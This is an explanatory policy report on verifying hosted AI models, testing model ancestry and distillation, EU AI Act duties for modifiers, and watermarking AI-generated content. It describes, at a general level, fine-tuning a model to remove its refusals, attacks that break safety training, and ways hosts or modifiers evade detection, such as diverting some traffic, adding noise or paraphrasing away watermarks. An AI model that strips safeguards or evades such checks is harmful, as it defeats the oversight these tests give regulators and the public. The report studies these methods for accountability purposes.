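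The companies behind those 11 services were not necessarily cheating, since an honest host may choose a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) or add a standard system prompt. A dishonest host can avoid detection by diverting only some requests to another model. Cai and colleagues found that when a host swapped in a compressed model for 20% of answers, the *Model Equality Testing* method did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, made that harder by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic and sending each one only once.

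*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accounts for honest variation by scoring how surprising each answer would be coming from the claimed model, correcting for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counting the answers that still look odd. A changed setting tends to move all the answers together, whereas a substitute model leaves a few that don't fit. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. In 13 of 16 set-ups, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents gave the method at least a 69% chance of catching a host that diverted 10% of its traffic. The two earlier tests caught nothing when adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation.

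The failures in *API-TAIL* are more relevant to a legal duty than its successes. In one of the 16 set-ups, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The detection rate never rose above 7%, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. A re-evaluation duty largely concerns small changes like this between snapshots. The method also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, doing so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A test based only on answers can therefore flag added instructions more often than an actual change of model.

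All of these tests need a trusted copy to compare against, which in practice limits them to open-weight models. For closed models, a tester can use the publisher's official service as the reference and check resellers against it. *KBF* (2026), which probes the edges of what a model knows, caught all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been substituted. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service. But this approach assumes that the official service is genuine, so it can't show whether OpenAI itself is serving the snapshot it tested.

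An outsider can at least find out whether an official service has changed. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. Even a small change to the weights can alter how often the model picks each one, so the tester repeats those prompts and watches for a shift. They tried this on 131 services, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an earlier method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only where the service reveals the probability of each token, which many don't. The method found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of services.

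These alarms are useful, but a new graphics chip or a software update can set one off as well as new weights can, and they don't show whether the model has become more dangerous. An alarm also shows only that the service differs from what it was when monitoring began. An evaluator could partly fix this by recording a baseline from the service while running the safety tests, so that later monitoring would compare the service with a model that someone had tested. None of these methods can show whether one model descends from another.

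A little cooperation from the publisher makes checking far more reliable. In a method tested by Karvonen and colleagues, the publisher shares the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices behind an answer. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can then rerun the answer and should get almost the same tokens. In their experiments, more than 98% matched, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect a model compressed to 4-bit precision almost perfectly. The method requires no extra computing from the publisher, but the verifier has to hold the weights and know the full settings, including any hidden system prompt. For a closed model, a government agency or licensed auditor could do that, but the public could not.

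### What would settle the question

Whether a duty to tie reports to hosted models is feasible depends on how much proof the law requires. Publishers could already name the snapshot they tested, publish its hash and keep a dated log of changes to prompts, filters and tools. Anthropic does the first, at least in part, and Replicate does something close to the second. These records would rest on the publisher's word, but the entries would be specific enough for a regulator to check, and it could punish the publisher for false ones.

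It is much less clear that a law could demand proof that doesn't depend on the publisher's honesty. The most direct test would be for a publisher to serve a frontier model from attested hardware for several months, under normal traffic and with its router, filters and tools in place. Engineers would record the added cost and any delays to urgent fixes, while an outside team tried to obtain a valid certificate for a different snapshot or an altered system prompt. If the added cost stayed at a few percent and the team failed, it would be hard to argue that such proof is impractical. If the certificates delayed urgent fixes, the law might have to require attestation only for the weights and rely on logs for everything else.

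Spot checks would be cheaper to try. An auditor would hold a copy of the weights and, with customers' permission, rerun a random sample of real answers. The publisher would sometimes switch to a compressed copy, a neighbouring snapshot or a new system prompt without warning, to see whether the auditor noticed. The published tests mostly use open-weight models and changes the researchers made themselves, so they give little idea of how well an auditor would do on a busy commercial service. Lawmakers most need the detection rate for small updates, such as the switch from M-1 to M-2, because publishers make them all the time.

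## Can a model's ancestry be established, and who answers for a copy?

Testers can usually show that one model descends from another if the descendant still contains its parent's weights, especially when they can examine those weights directly. They are much less reliable when a model has only been trained on another model's answers. Responsibility is harder to settle. Under current EU guidance, it can be unclear who, if anyone, answers for changes to a copy, even when its parentage is certain.

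### How one model descends from another

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Besides quantization, developers can compress a model by pruning, which removes parts of the network. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B began as a pruned Llama 3.1-8B, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) traced its layers to particular layers of the larger model.

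In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the answers of another model (the teacher) without copying its weights. The student often starts from the weights of a third model, so it has two parents. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, started from the weights of a model in Alibaba's Qwen family and learned its way of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1.

A duty on a publisher does not bind the people who download its weights. The publisher of Model M, the invented example, may not know about the copy of M-2 that a stranger stripped of its refusals in August. If the stranger had instead distilled M through the company's paid service, the company could have looked up the customer account, but the resulting model would contain nothing the company had released.

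### Records that could travel with a copy

One remedy is a record that each modifier extends and passes on. The EU's documentation form already has a field for earlier models, but publishers don't have to make the form public, so the next modifier may never see it.

The public summary of training data is more useful here because anyone can read it. The Commission published its template on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' alert *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Someone who modifies a model heavily enough to count as its provider has to summarize only the data used in the modification, so a reader also needs each ancestor's summary to cover all the training data. Some summaries will have gaps, because publishers of models from before August 2025 can leave out information that they no longer have, or could retrieve only at disproportionate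 cost, if they disclose and justify the omission. Distillation can leave a gap too. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their data include synthetic material, but that disclosure doesn't identify the teacher model.

An AI bill of materials would put all of this in one machine-readable file. As *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains, the idea comes from manufacturing, where companies list a product's parts, and software companies adopted it to track what they run and where it came from. Two widely used formats are SPDX, which the Linux Foundation develops, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP.

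Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 was a good fit for AI models when *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* compared them in October 2025. SPDX had natural places for a model's identity, licence and benchmark results, while CycloneDX had little beyond basic identity. Neither had a dedicated field for quantization or for adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. Anyone making such changes would have to describe them in free text, which software can't search reliably.

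A truthful record for the August copy might look like this. The fields are illustrative and don't follow either format exactly.

| Field | Entry | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | August copy, version 1, with a hash of its files | Hash the download and compare |
| Parent | M-2, with the hash from the publisher's release | Run a statistical test of ancestry |
| Earlier ancestor | M-1 | Consult the publisher's record |
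| Change | Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples to remove refusals | Ask the copy questions that M-2 refuses |
| Training data | March summary for M-1; nothing for May's fine-tuning; August examples attached | Rely mostly on the publisher's and modifier's word |
| Safeguards | No refusals, request filter or image marker | Test the copy directly |
| Capability tests | None for this copy or for M-2; M-1 solved 40% of hacking tasks without internet access | Read the March report |
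| Responsible person | A user name | Possibly no way to check |

A modifier who wants to hide a model's ancestry can delete the parent field. Even an honest modifier can report the gaps the publisher left but can't fill the one in May's training data.

### Testing ancestry from a model's answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test of a model's ancestry for cases where the record is missing or false. Its example is a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch. The tester only needs to be able to send prompts to the models.

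The tester chooses many short random prompts with no obvious continuation and records the next token that each model picks. A fine-tuned model tends to agree with its parent unusually often. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the tester also compares the suspect with a set of control models that are definitely not its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with its alleged parent no more often than with that control:

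H₀: μ ≤ μᵢ

Here μ is the rate of agreement with the alleged parent, and μᵢ is the rate of agreement with control i.

Suppose the August copy agrees with M-2 on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 370. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1% of the time, which is a p-value of 0.01. The tester concludes that the copy descends from M-2 only after rejecting the null hypothesis of equal rates for every control, with a correction that limits the overall risk of a chance false positive to 5%. A low p-value is good evidence that the extra similarity is real, but it doesn't prove descent, because two models can also become similar by training on the same data.

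Nikolić and his co-authors tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. With 3,000 prompts, about 90% to 95% of the ancestry claims were correct (the test's precision), and the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs (its recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up faint similarities that had other causes. The test also needed plenty of suitable controls. With only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on a more varied set.

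These models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the study did not test modifiers who were trying to evade detection. A modifier who knew about the test could add noise to the copy's answers. Precision would also fall in a large repository where few models descend from the parent. Suppose a host screens 100,000 models, 1,000 of which descend from M-2, with a test that catches 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would flag 900 descendants and 990 other models, so the host would need more evidence before removing anything.

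Because M-1 and M-2 are closely related, the August copy would probably resemble both, and a regulator may need to know which one it came from to decide which model report applies. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of all related models at a chosen level of confidence. Returning a set is better justified than naming a single parent on weak evidence, but it may not show which snapshot the modifier used.

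### Testing ancestry from the weights

The weights give much stronger evidence. Zhu, Ahmed and their co-authors use the fact that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections changes the file but not the model's behaviour. If two models are trained from separate random starting points, the fifth unit in one has no special relationship to the fifth unit in the other, but if one model descends from the other, those units will probably still be similar.

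The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. A simple version of the test compares the original pair with 99 versions in which the tester has shuffled one model's units. If the original pair is more alike than all 99, the p-value is 0.01. A faster version can produce much smaller p-values. Among 21 models with the same Llama design, 69 of the 210 pairs were related, and the faster test found all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training.

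The method also gave no false alarm for two models trained on the same data from different random starts. Methods that compare what models are likely to write can get such cases wrong. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses a fingerprint based on the words a model is most likely to produce. After a correction for vocabulary, it scored independently trained models with identical data at 0.35, close to the 0.33 for fine-tuned versions of a shared base.

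A modifier can defeat the basic weight test by reordering the model's units. Zhu and colleagues built a version that resists this. It matches the two models' units twice, using different internal signals each time, and checks whether the matchings agree. It works between models of different designs, and it still detected a Llama descendant after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 unrelated pairs it produced low values about as often as a true p-value would.

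Newer methods have different weaknesses. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that its own fingerprint scores near-perfectly after fine-tuning, and that an older parameter-based method lost almost all sign of ancestry after pruning. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal pattern of refusal. That pattern survives quantization, ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training. The stranger used such an attack in August, so this fingerprint would be a poor choice for finding the copy.

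A test that compares weights needs the weights of both models. If the stranger offered the copy only through an API, a regulator would have to inspect the server or go back to testing the copy's answers.

### How well can anyone detect distillation?

Zhu, Ahmed and their co-authors count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if its weights were randomly initialized separately. Detecting distillation therefore requires a different kind of test. Testing the student model alone works badly because some teachers' answers are easy for almost any model to predict.

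Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get around this by comparing the student with an earlier model from the same family. For each candidate teacher, they measure how surprising its answers are to both models:

score = surprise to the earlier model − surprise to the student

Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token, averaged over the answer. The most likely teacher is the one with the highest score, because the student's ability to predict its answers has improved the most.

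The method works very well if the tester already knows that one of the candidates was the teacher. It picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers had trained, and for all seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with ten candidates to choose from. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

Telling whether any distillation took place is harder. The method was right in 83% of cases when calibrated on other students of the same teacher, but in only 61% when the teacher was outside the calibration set. Guessing would have scored 50%. The method detected only one of seven students of a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

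Accuracy in naming the teacher fell to zero when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. This seriously limits the method, because customers of some closed models see only an answer or a summary of the reasoning. The tester also needs an earlier model for comparison and the suspect model's token probabilities, which many hosted services withhold. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, instead trained their own distilled and undistilled models to learn what each looks like. They detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but the study was preliminary and used a single teacher and small models.

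These limits matter for emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, which could extend to models trained "in substantial part" on a suspended model's outputs. If 32 examples can leave a detectable trace, a positive test doesn't prove that the training was substantial. A regulator would probably need the developer's training records or the teacher's customer logs to show that it was.

### The EU threshold for modifiers

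A test might prove that the August copy descends from M-2 without establishing who has to report on it. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that a modifier becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

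For many language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose that M has 500 billion parameters, that the company trained it on 100 trillion tokens, and that each of the stranger's 10,000 examples has 1,000 tokens.

- Original training took 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^26 operations.
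- The threshold is a third of that, or 10^26 operations.
- The stranger's fine-tuning took 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations.

The stranger used less than a three-millionth of the threshold amount. To cross it, they would have to train M-2 on more than 33 trillion tokens.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is still over 100,000 times what the stranger used. Oddly, under this fallback, a company that used 10^25 operations to modify a very large model like M would become a provider if it had no way to work out M's training figure, but not if M's publisher had disclosed it.

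The criterion measures effort, and removing a model's refusals takes very little. A regulator could argue that the August copy meets the underlying test anyway, because a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests poses a significantly different risk. But that argument would depart from the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which describes new providers as exceptional, "specifically" those who exceed the one-third figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

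The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The Llama descendant with 37.5% more training would have met it if a single outside modifier had done all the work. A modifier who qualifies has to document only the change and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties of Article 55.

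The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines establish who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies. The AI Office has since published answers to further questions, which link responsibility to the level of modification and to control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

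The rules fit merged and distilled models awkwardly. If someone merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the Commission counts the training of both parents. That brings the merged model to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Yet merging can take almost no computing, so whoever merges them would be far below the one-third threshold. For a distilled model, the teacher's training doesn't count. A developer could train a student of M from scratch, pass on some of M's dangerous abilities and stay well under 10^25. The developer would then have only the basic duties of a provider, unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk.

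### Duties once the weights are public

Because a publisher can't recall open weights or update them on other people's machines, its most useful duty is to test the worst case before release. The publisher would remove the model's refusals, train it for tasks such as hacking, give it good tools and measure what it could do. The stranger's fine-tuning took one ten-millionth of the computing that went into training M, so cost is a weak excuse for not at least removing the refusals.

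The Commission's reasoning also supports such a duty. The Commission transfers responsibility to heavy modifiers partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how their changes will affect systemic risk, but a publisher can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. Some later tools and training methods will be impossible to foresee, so the worst-case result should leave a wide margin of safety.

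After release, the publisher can still maintain a signed lineage record and publish warnings. In the EU, it must keep assessing a model with systemic risk throughout the model's life, including its use. If M's publisher learned in September that M-2 was unexpectedly good at a new kind of attack, it could issue a warning tied to M-2's hash. Software could then alert anyone whose bill of materials listed that hash as a parent.

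That fails if the stranger has deleted the parent field. A licence could help a little, because the EU guidelines let an open-source licence require modifiers to credit the original author. Deleting the credit would then breach the licence, but the publisher would still have to find the stranger to enforce it.

Modifiers know best what they changed, but few small ones could pay for a full evaluation. A reasonable duty for them would be to name the parent model, describe the change and list the safeguards and test results that no longer apply. Fine-tuning through a publisher's API is different, because the publisher keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier, so the publisher could be responsible for versions customers create this way.

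Hosts are much easier to find than anonymous users who modify models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to publishers on 24 August 2026. A request sent to a user name may never get an answer. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository.

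A new law could require repositories to ask uploaders to name each model's parent, pass on warnings, and screen uploads for descendants of models with known problems. Screening needn't be very expensive, since the tester can collect the parent's and controls' answers once and reuse them for every upload, though someone would still have to review the false alarms. A company that runs a copy on its own servers could do more, because it can add a filter or switch the copy off. None of these duties would affect a person who has already downloaded the copy and runs it at home.

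## Can AI-generated content be traced to a model?

People who see a picture, hear a recording or read a text may want to know whether it came from an AI model. The publisher of a model can often tell that one of its models was involved if it marked the content when it was generated and nobody has since rewritten or converted it. Identifying which model is harder, because a mark usually identifies a company or product rather than a specific model snapshot.

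Publishers mark content mainly by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a statistical pattern in the content itself.

### Signed records attached to a file

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Under the standard, an image gets its record, called a Content Credential, as follows:

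1. The publisher's software writes down how the image came about, including the tool, the time and the fact that AI generated it.
2. The software adds a hash of the image, signs the record as a publisher would sign model weights, and stores it in the file.
3. A viewer's software checks the hash and the signature, which reveals whether someone has altered the image without updating the record.
4. An editing program that supports the standard can add a signed record of its own changes.

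False alarms are very rare, because forging a signature requires the key. But a signed record can still mislead if, for example, someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen and gets a genuine credential from the camera.

The bigger weakness is that the record is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove it. Text copied from a chat window can't carry a record. Social platforms may also ignore a record that survives. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real.

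### A pattern in the choice of words

A text watermark is part of the wording, so it stays in the text when someone copies it. Google has used its SynthID-Text method in Gemini since 2024, and Claude now uses a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and normally a random number determines which word is used. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead.

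A simplified version shows how this leaves a signal. Suppose the key gives every possible next word a 0 or a 1, effectively at random, and gives out new numbers whenever the preceding words change. The model draws two candidates in its usual way and keeps the one with the higher number, breaking ties at random. If the candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 three times out of four. If both draws produce the same word, there is nothing to choose between, and that word has a 1 only half the time. So

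average number = 0.5 + 0.25 × d

where d is the chance that the two draws differ. When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, d is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When the model is 99% sure of the next word, d is about 0.02 and the average is 0.505, which is almost no signal. Text written without the key averages 0.5.

A detector with the key works out the number for each word in a passage and takes the average. Over 100 words, chance typically moves the average by about 0.05, enough to hide a true increase of 0.03. Over 2,500 words, chance moves it by only about 0.01, so the same increase is detectable. Editing weakens the signal because the new words average 0.5 and also change the numbers that the detector calculates for the words just after them.

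The real method runs several rounds of this contest for each token. The key's rankings are effectively random and don't favour any word overall, so the watermark need not make the writing worse.

### How well text watermarks work

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, they generated one answer with the watermark, one without it, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different random seed. The second unwatermarked answer showed how much two answers differ without a watermark.

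When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake, the detector caught only 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. At 400 tokens, it caught 56% on one model and 59% on the other. These rates may understate what a company can achieve, because the detector took a simple average and a trained one might do better. A company might also use a stronger setting.

The watermark changed the prose no more than a new random seed did. In code, it had no measurable effect on correctness for Gemma but reduced the share of working programs for Llama by about three percentage points. Detection in code was close to chance. Code leaves a model few free choices, and between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark.

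The Commission's final guidelines exempt source code from the EU's detectability requirement, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, so a weak signal in code doesn't break the rule. Nemecek and colleagues assume instead that EU law requires code to be as detectable as other AI-generated content.

Earlier studies that Nemecek and colleagues review found that text watermarks largely survive light editing. They also survive when marked passages are mixed into human writing, as long as enough marked words remain. Paraphrasing with a second model weakens them substantially, and translation generally destroys them. In theory, anyone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can eventually remove any watermark that leaves quality intact. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, also treat strong watermarking as impossible against someone who keeps adapting. Text watermarks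 are therefore useful for finding ordinary, careless use of AI, but much less useful against someone determined to deceive.

A positive result doesn't prove that the model was the author either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy up a human draft could produce a marked document. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a mark. Both can be right, because the strength of the mark depends on how much Claude rewrites. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the original.

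### Pictures, sound and video

An image has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph does. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which uses neural networks both to make changes too small for people to see and to detect those changes later. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. In Google's own tests, a variant offered to partners resisted common alterations better than the other published methods tested. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for its images, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Audio watermarks work on the same principle, making small changes to the signal that listeners don't notice.

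It makes sense to use both a watermark and a signed record. The watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the record, and the record can hold details, such as a time and an editing history, that a watermark can't easily carry.

Until recently, few companies used either well. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, a March 2025 audit, checked the documentation, available code and output of 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate machine-readable marking. New laws have quickly changed this, at least on paper. By early December 2026, Anthropic listed text watermarks for 19 Claude models, including several it released before the law applied. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

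### How far to trust a flag

When marked items are rare, many of a detector's flags are wrong even if the detector is accurate, as happens with rare descendants in a large model repository. Suppose a school or newspaper checks 10,000 items, few of them marked, with a detector that catches 95% of marked items and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would wrongly flag almost 100 items.

If 1% of 10,000 items carry a mark, the detector catches 95 of the 100 marked items and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so about 49% of its flags are right. If 10% carry a mark, it catches 950 of 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of 9,000, so about 91% of its flags are right.

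The same calculation with the 39% detection rate for 200-token passages gives worse results:

| Share of items that carry a mark | Flags that are right, if the detector catches 95% | Flags that are right, if it catches 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 28% |
| 10% | 91% | 81% |

Requiring stronger evidence would reduce a detector's false alarms but make it miss more marked items. Google's public detector can also answer "uncertain", which is a sensible way to handle borderline cases. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrates its detector or how often the detector errs across large numbers of real texts, so nobody outside the companies knows the real error rates.

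### What the laws require

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market a grace period, which ended on 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines exempt short outputs such as captions, standard editing such as spell-checking, and translations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

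The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is separate from the code on model safety, requires signatories to put both a signed record and a watermark on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that the drafters discussed the limit with major providers and set it at 200 tokens because watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. This reason doesn't address whether the watermark can be detected. The detector in the SynthID-Text study missed 61% of marked passages at about the length where the duty to watermark begins.

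Signatories must also provide a free detector, although they may restrict text detection to regulators, journalists, researchers and other verified experts, as Anthropic does now. By 2 February 2027, the detectors must work together well enough that nobody has to try each company's in turn. The marks must withstand cropping, compression, screenshots and paraphrasing as far as technically feasible, but the code sets no minimum detection rate. Companies test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

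The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or DeepSeek. As with the safety code, companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from 1 January. It covers publicly accessible generators of images, video and audio with more than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the output, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to check for provenance data in a widely adopted format from 1 January 2027. Camera makers will have to offer hidden disclosures on new devices from 2028.

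China's labelling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025. Services must put visible labels on content that could mislead people. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, containing the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. They must also warn users when a file has no label but appears to come from AI.

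None of these laws reliably links content to a snapshot. The EU code encourages signatories to record the company's and system's names, but leaves the model's name and version optional. According to Mondaq, California's hidden disclosure must give the provider's name and the system's name and version, as far as is feasible. If the publisher of Model M, the invented example, switched its image app from M-1 to M-2 without renaming the app, the mark might not change. Adding a snapshot name to the signed record would be easy. A watermark would need either a separate key for each snapshot or a way to carry a short message.

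### Should the duty apply to the model?

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not the models inside them. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the first draft of the marking code would have placed firm obligations on model publishers that signed it, but the final version only encourages them to build in marking. Openly licensed systems have to comply too, but according to Reed Smith, the final guidelines treat openly licensed components, including models, differently. M's publisher therefore has to mark the images from its own service. It probably has no such duty when it releases M-2's weights, and a start-up that builds an app on them would have to add the marks itself.

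The practical case for putting the duty on the model's publisher is that thousands of products run on a few models, and a small firm is unlikely to design a good watermark or run a detector. If the publisher provides both, all those products benefit and there are fewer detectors to consult. Anthropic already watermarks text at the model level, so the mark is present whether a customer reaches Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The guidelines let the customer rely on such a mark if the customer can show that it works.

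Watermarks are an unreliable way to trace content from open-weight models. SynthID-Text depends on the software that picks each word, and anyone who downloads a model can run it with different software. Developers can also try to train a mark into the weights. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, a 2025 comparison that included such methods, found that none of the methods it compared met all four EU standards of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models while the code was in draft. Under the final version, a publisher that uses an open licence need only tell users in its documentation not to remove metadata marks.

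From January 2027, California will bar sites that offer models for download from knowingly providing a generative system that fails to make the required disclosures. This should make marking more common, since many people will use the default software, but it won't stop someone from deliberately removing the marking.

The privacy objection applies to hosted models too. The published SynthID-Text method stores nothing about the user. But if a company gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by finding the matching key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test whether a company does this. Anthropic says that its watermark can't identify a person or organisation, but only an independent audit of how it manages its keys could confirm that. Signed records raise a similar concern, because a time or an account name could expose someone who films an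 abuse and uses AI to blur the faces. The law should therefore require details of the model but not of the user.

The hardest problem is that people may start to trust content that has no mark. If half of a large batch of 200-token passages are watermarked AI text and the detector catches 39% of that half, about 38% of the passages it doesn't flag still come from AI. The share would be higher if some of the other passages came from models that don't use watermarks. Software that judges writing by its style can catch some of these, but the code's drafters thought such tools too immature to rely on.

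Requiring publishers of hosted models to watermark output still seems worthwhile, because the measured harm to quality is small and watermarks help trace the large amount of content that nobody tries to disguise. The requirement would be much more useful if publishers also had to disclose their detectors' error rates by length and type of content. They could also give outside testers matched samples with and without the watermark, which Nemecek and colleagues say would take little more than changing a setting. For open-weight models, publishers could reasonably be required to ship the watermarking software switched on, without being held responsible when someone switches it off. A detector that finds no watermark should report "no mark found", never "written by a human".

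## Do standard formats make capability claims comparable and checkable?

Standard formats help readers compare capability claims, mainly because a blank field reveals what a publisher left out. They can't show whether the publisher tested the model well or reported every result. There is little evidence so far that people who read standard reports judge a model's risk more accurately.

### From datasheets to system cards

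The first standard formats each covered a single component of an AI system. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer a fixed list of questions about how and why they collected it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and measured performance. System cards later covered the whole product, including its filters and tools. They also grew much longer, and each company still largely decides what to include in its own.

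*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) found little consistency in the details companies give about tests for dangerous abilities. Some companies had significantly altered published tests without clearly explaining the changes.

### How much a score can show

Suppose the publisher of Model M, the invented example, writes that the model "did not succeed" in breaking into a practice network. That could mean one failed attempt or a thousand. If it means 0 successes in 50 attempts, a reader can work out the highest success rate, p, that would still produce 50 straight failures 5% of the time:

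(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

If all 50 attempts fail, the reader can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 6%. But an attacker can try again, and at a rate of 5.8%, 20 attempts would give about a 70% chance of at least one success. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the publisher would need about 300 failures in a row. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, so ten attempts at each of five networks would be weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 50.

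Suppose that M answers 18 of 60 biology questions correctly (30%). The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 60), or about 0.059, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 12 points. M's underlying rate could plausibly be from 18% to 42%. If a rival's model answers 27 of a different set of 60 correctly, the gap is 15 points with a margin of about 17, so it could easily be due to chance.

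If both models answered the same 60 questions, results for each question would allow a sharper comparison. Suppose both models got the same 17 questions right, the rival alone got another 10, and M alone got one. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 1% of the time. But the totals would be the same if both models got 7 questions right, the rival alone got 20, and M alone got 11, and chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 15% of the time. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell which case occurred.

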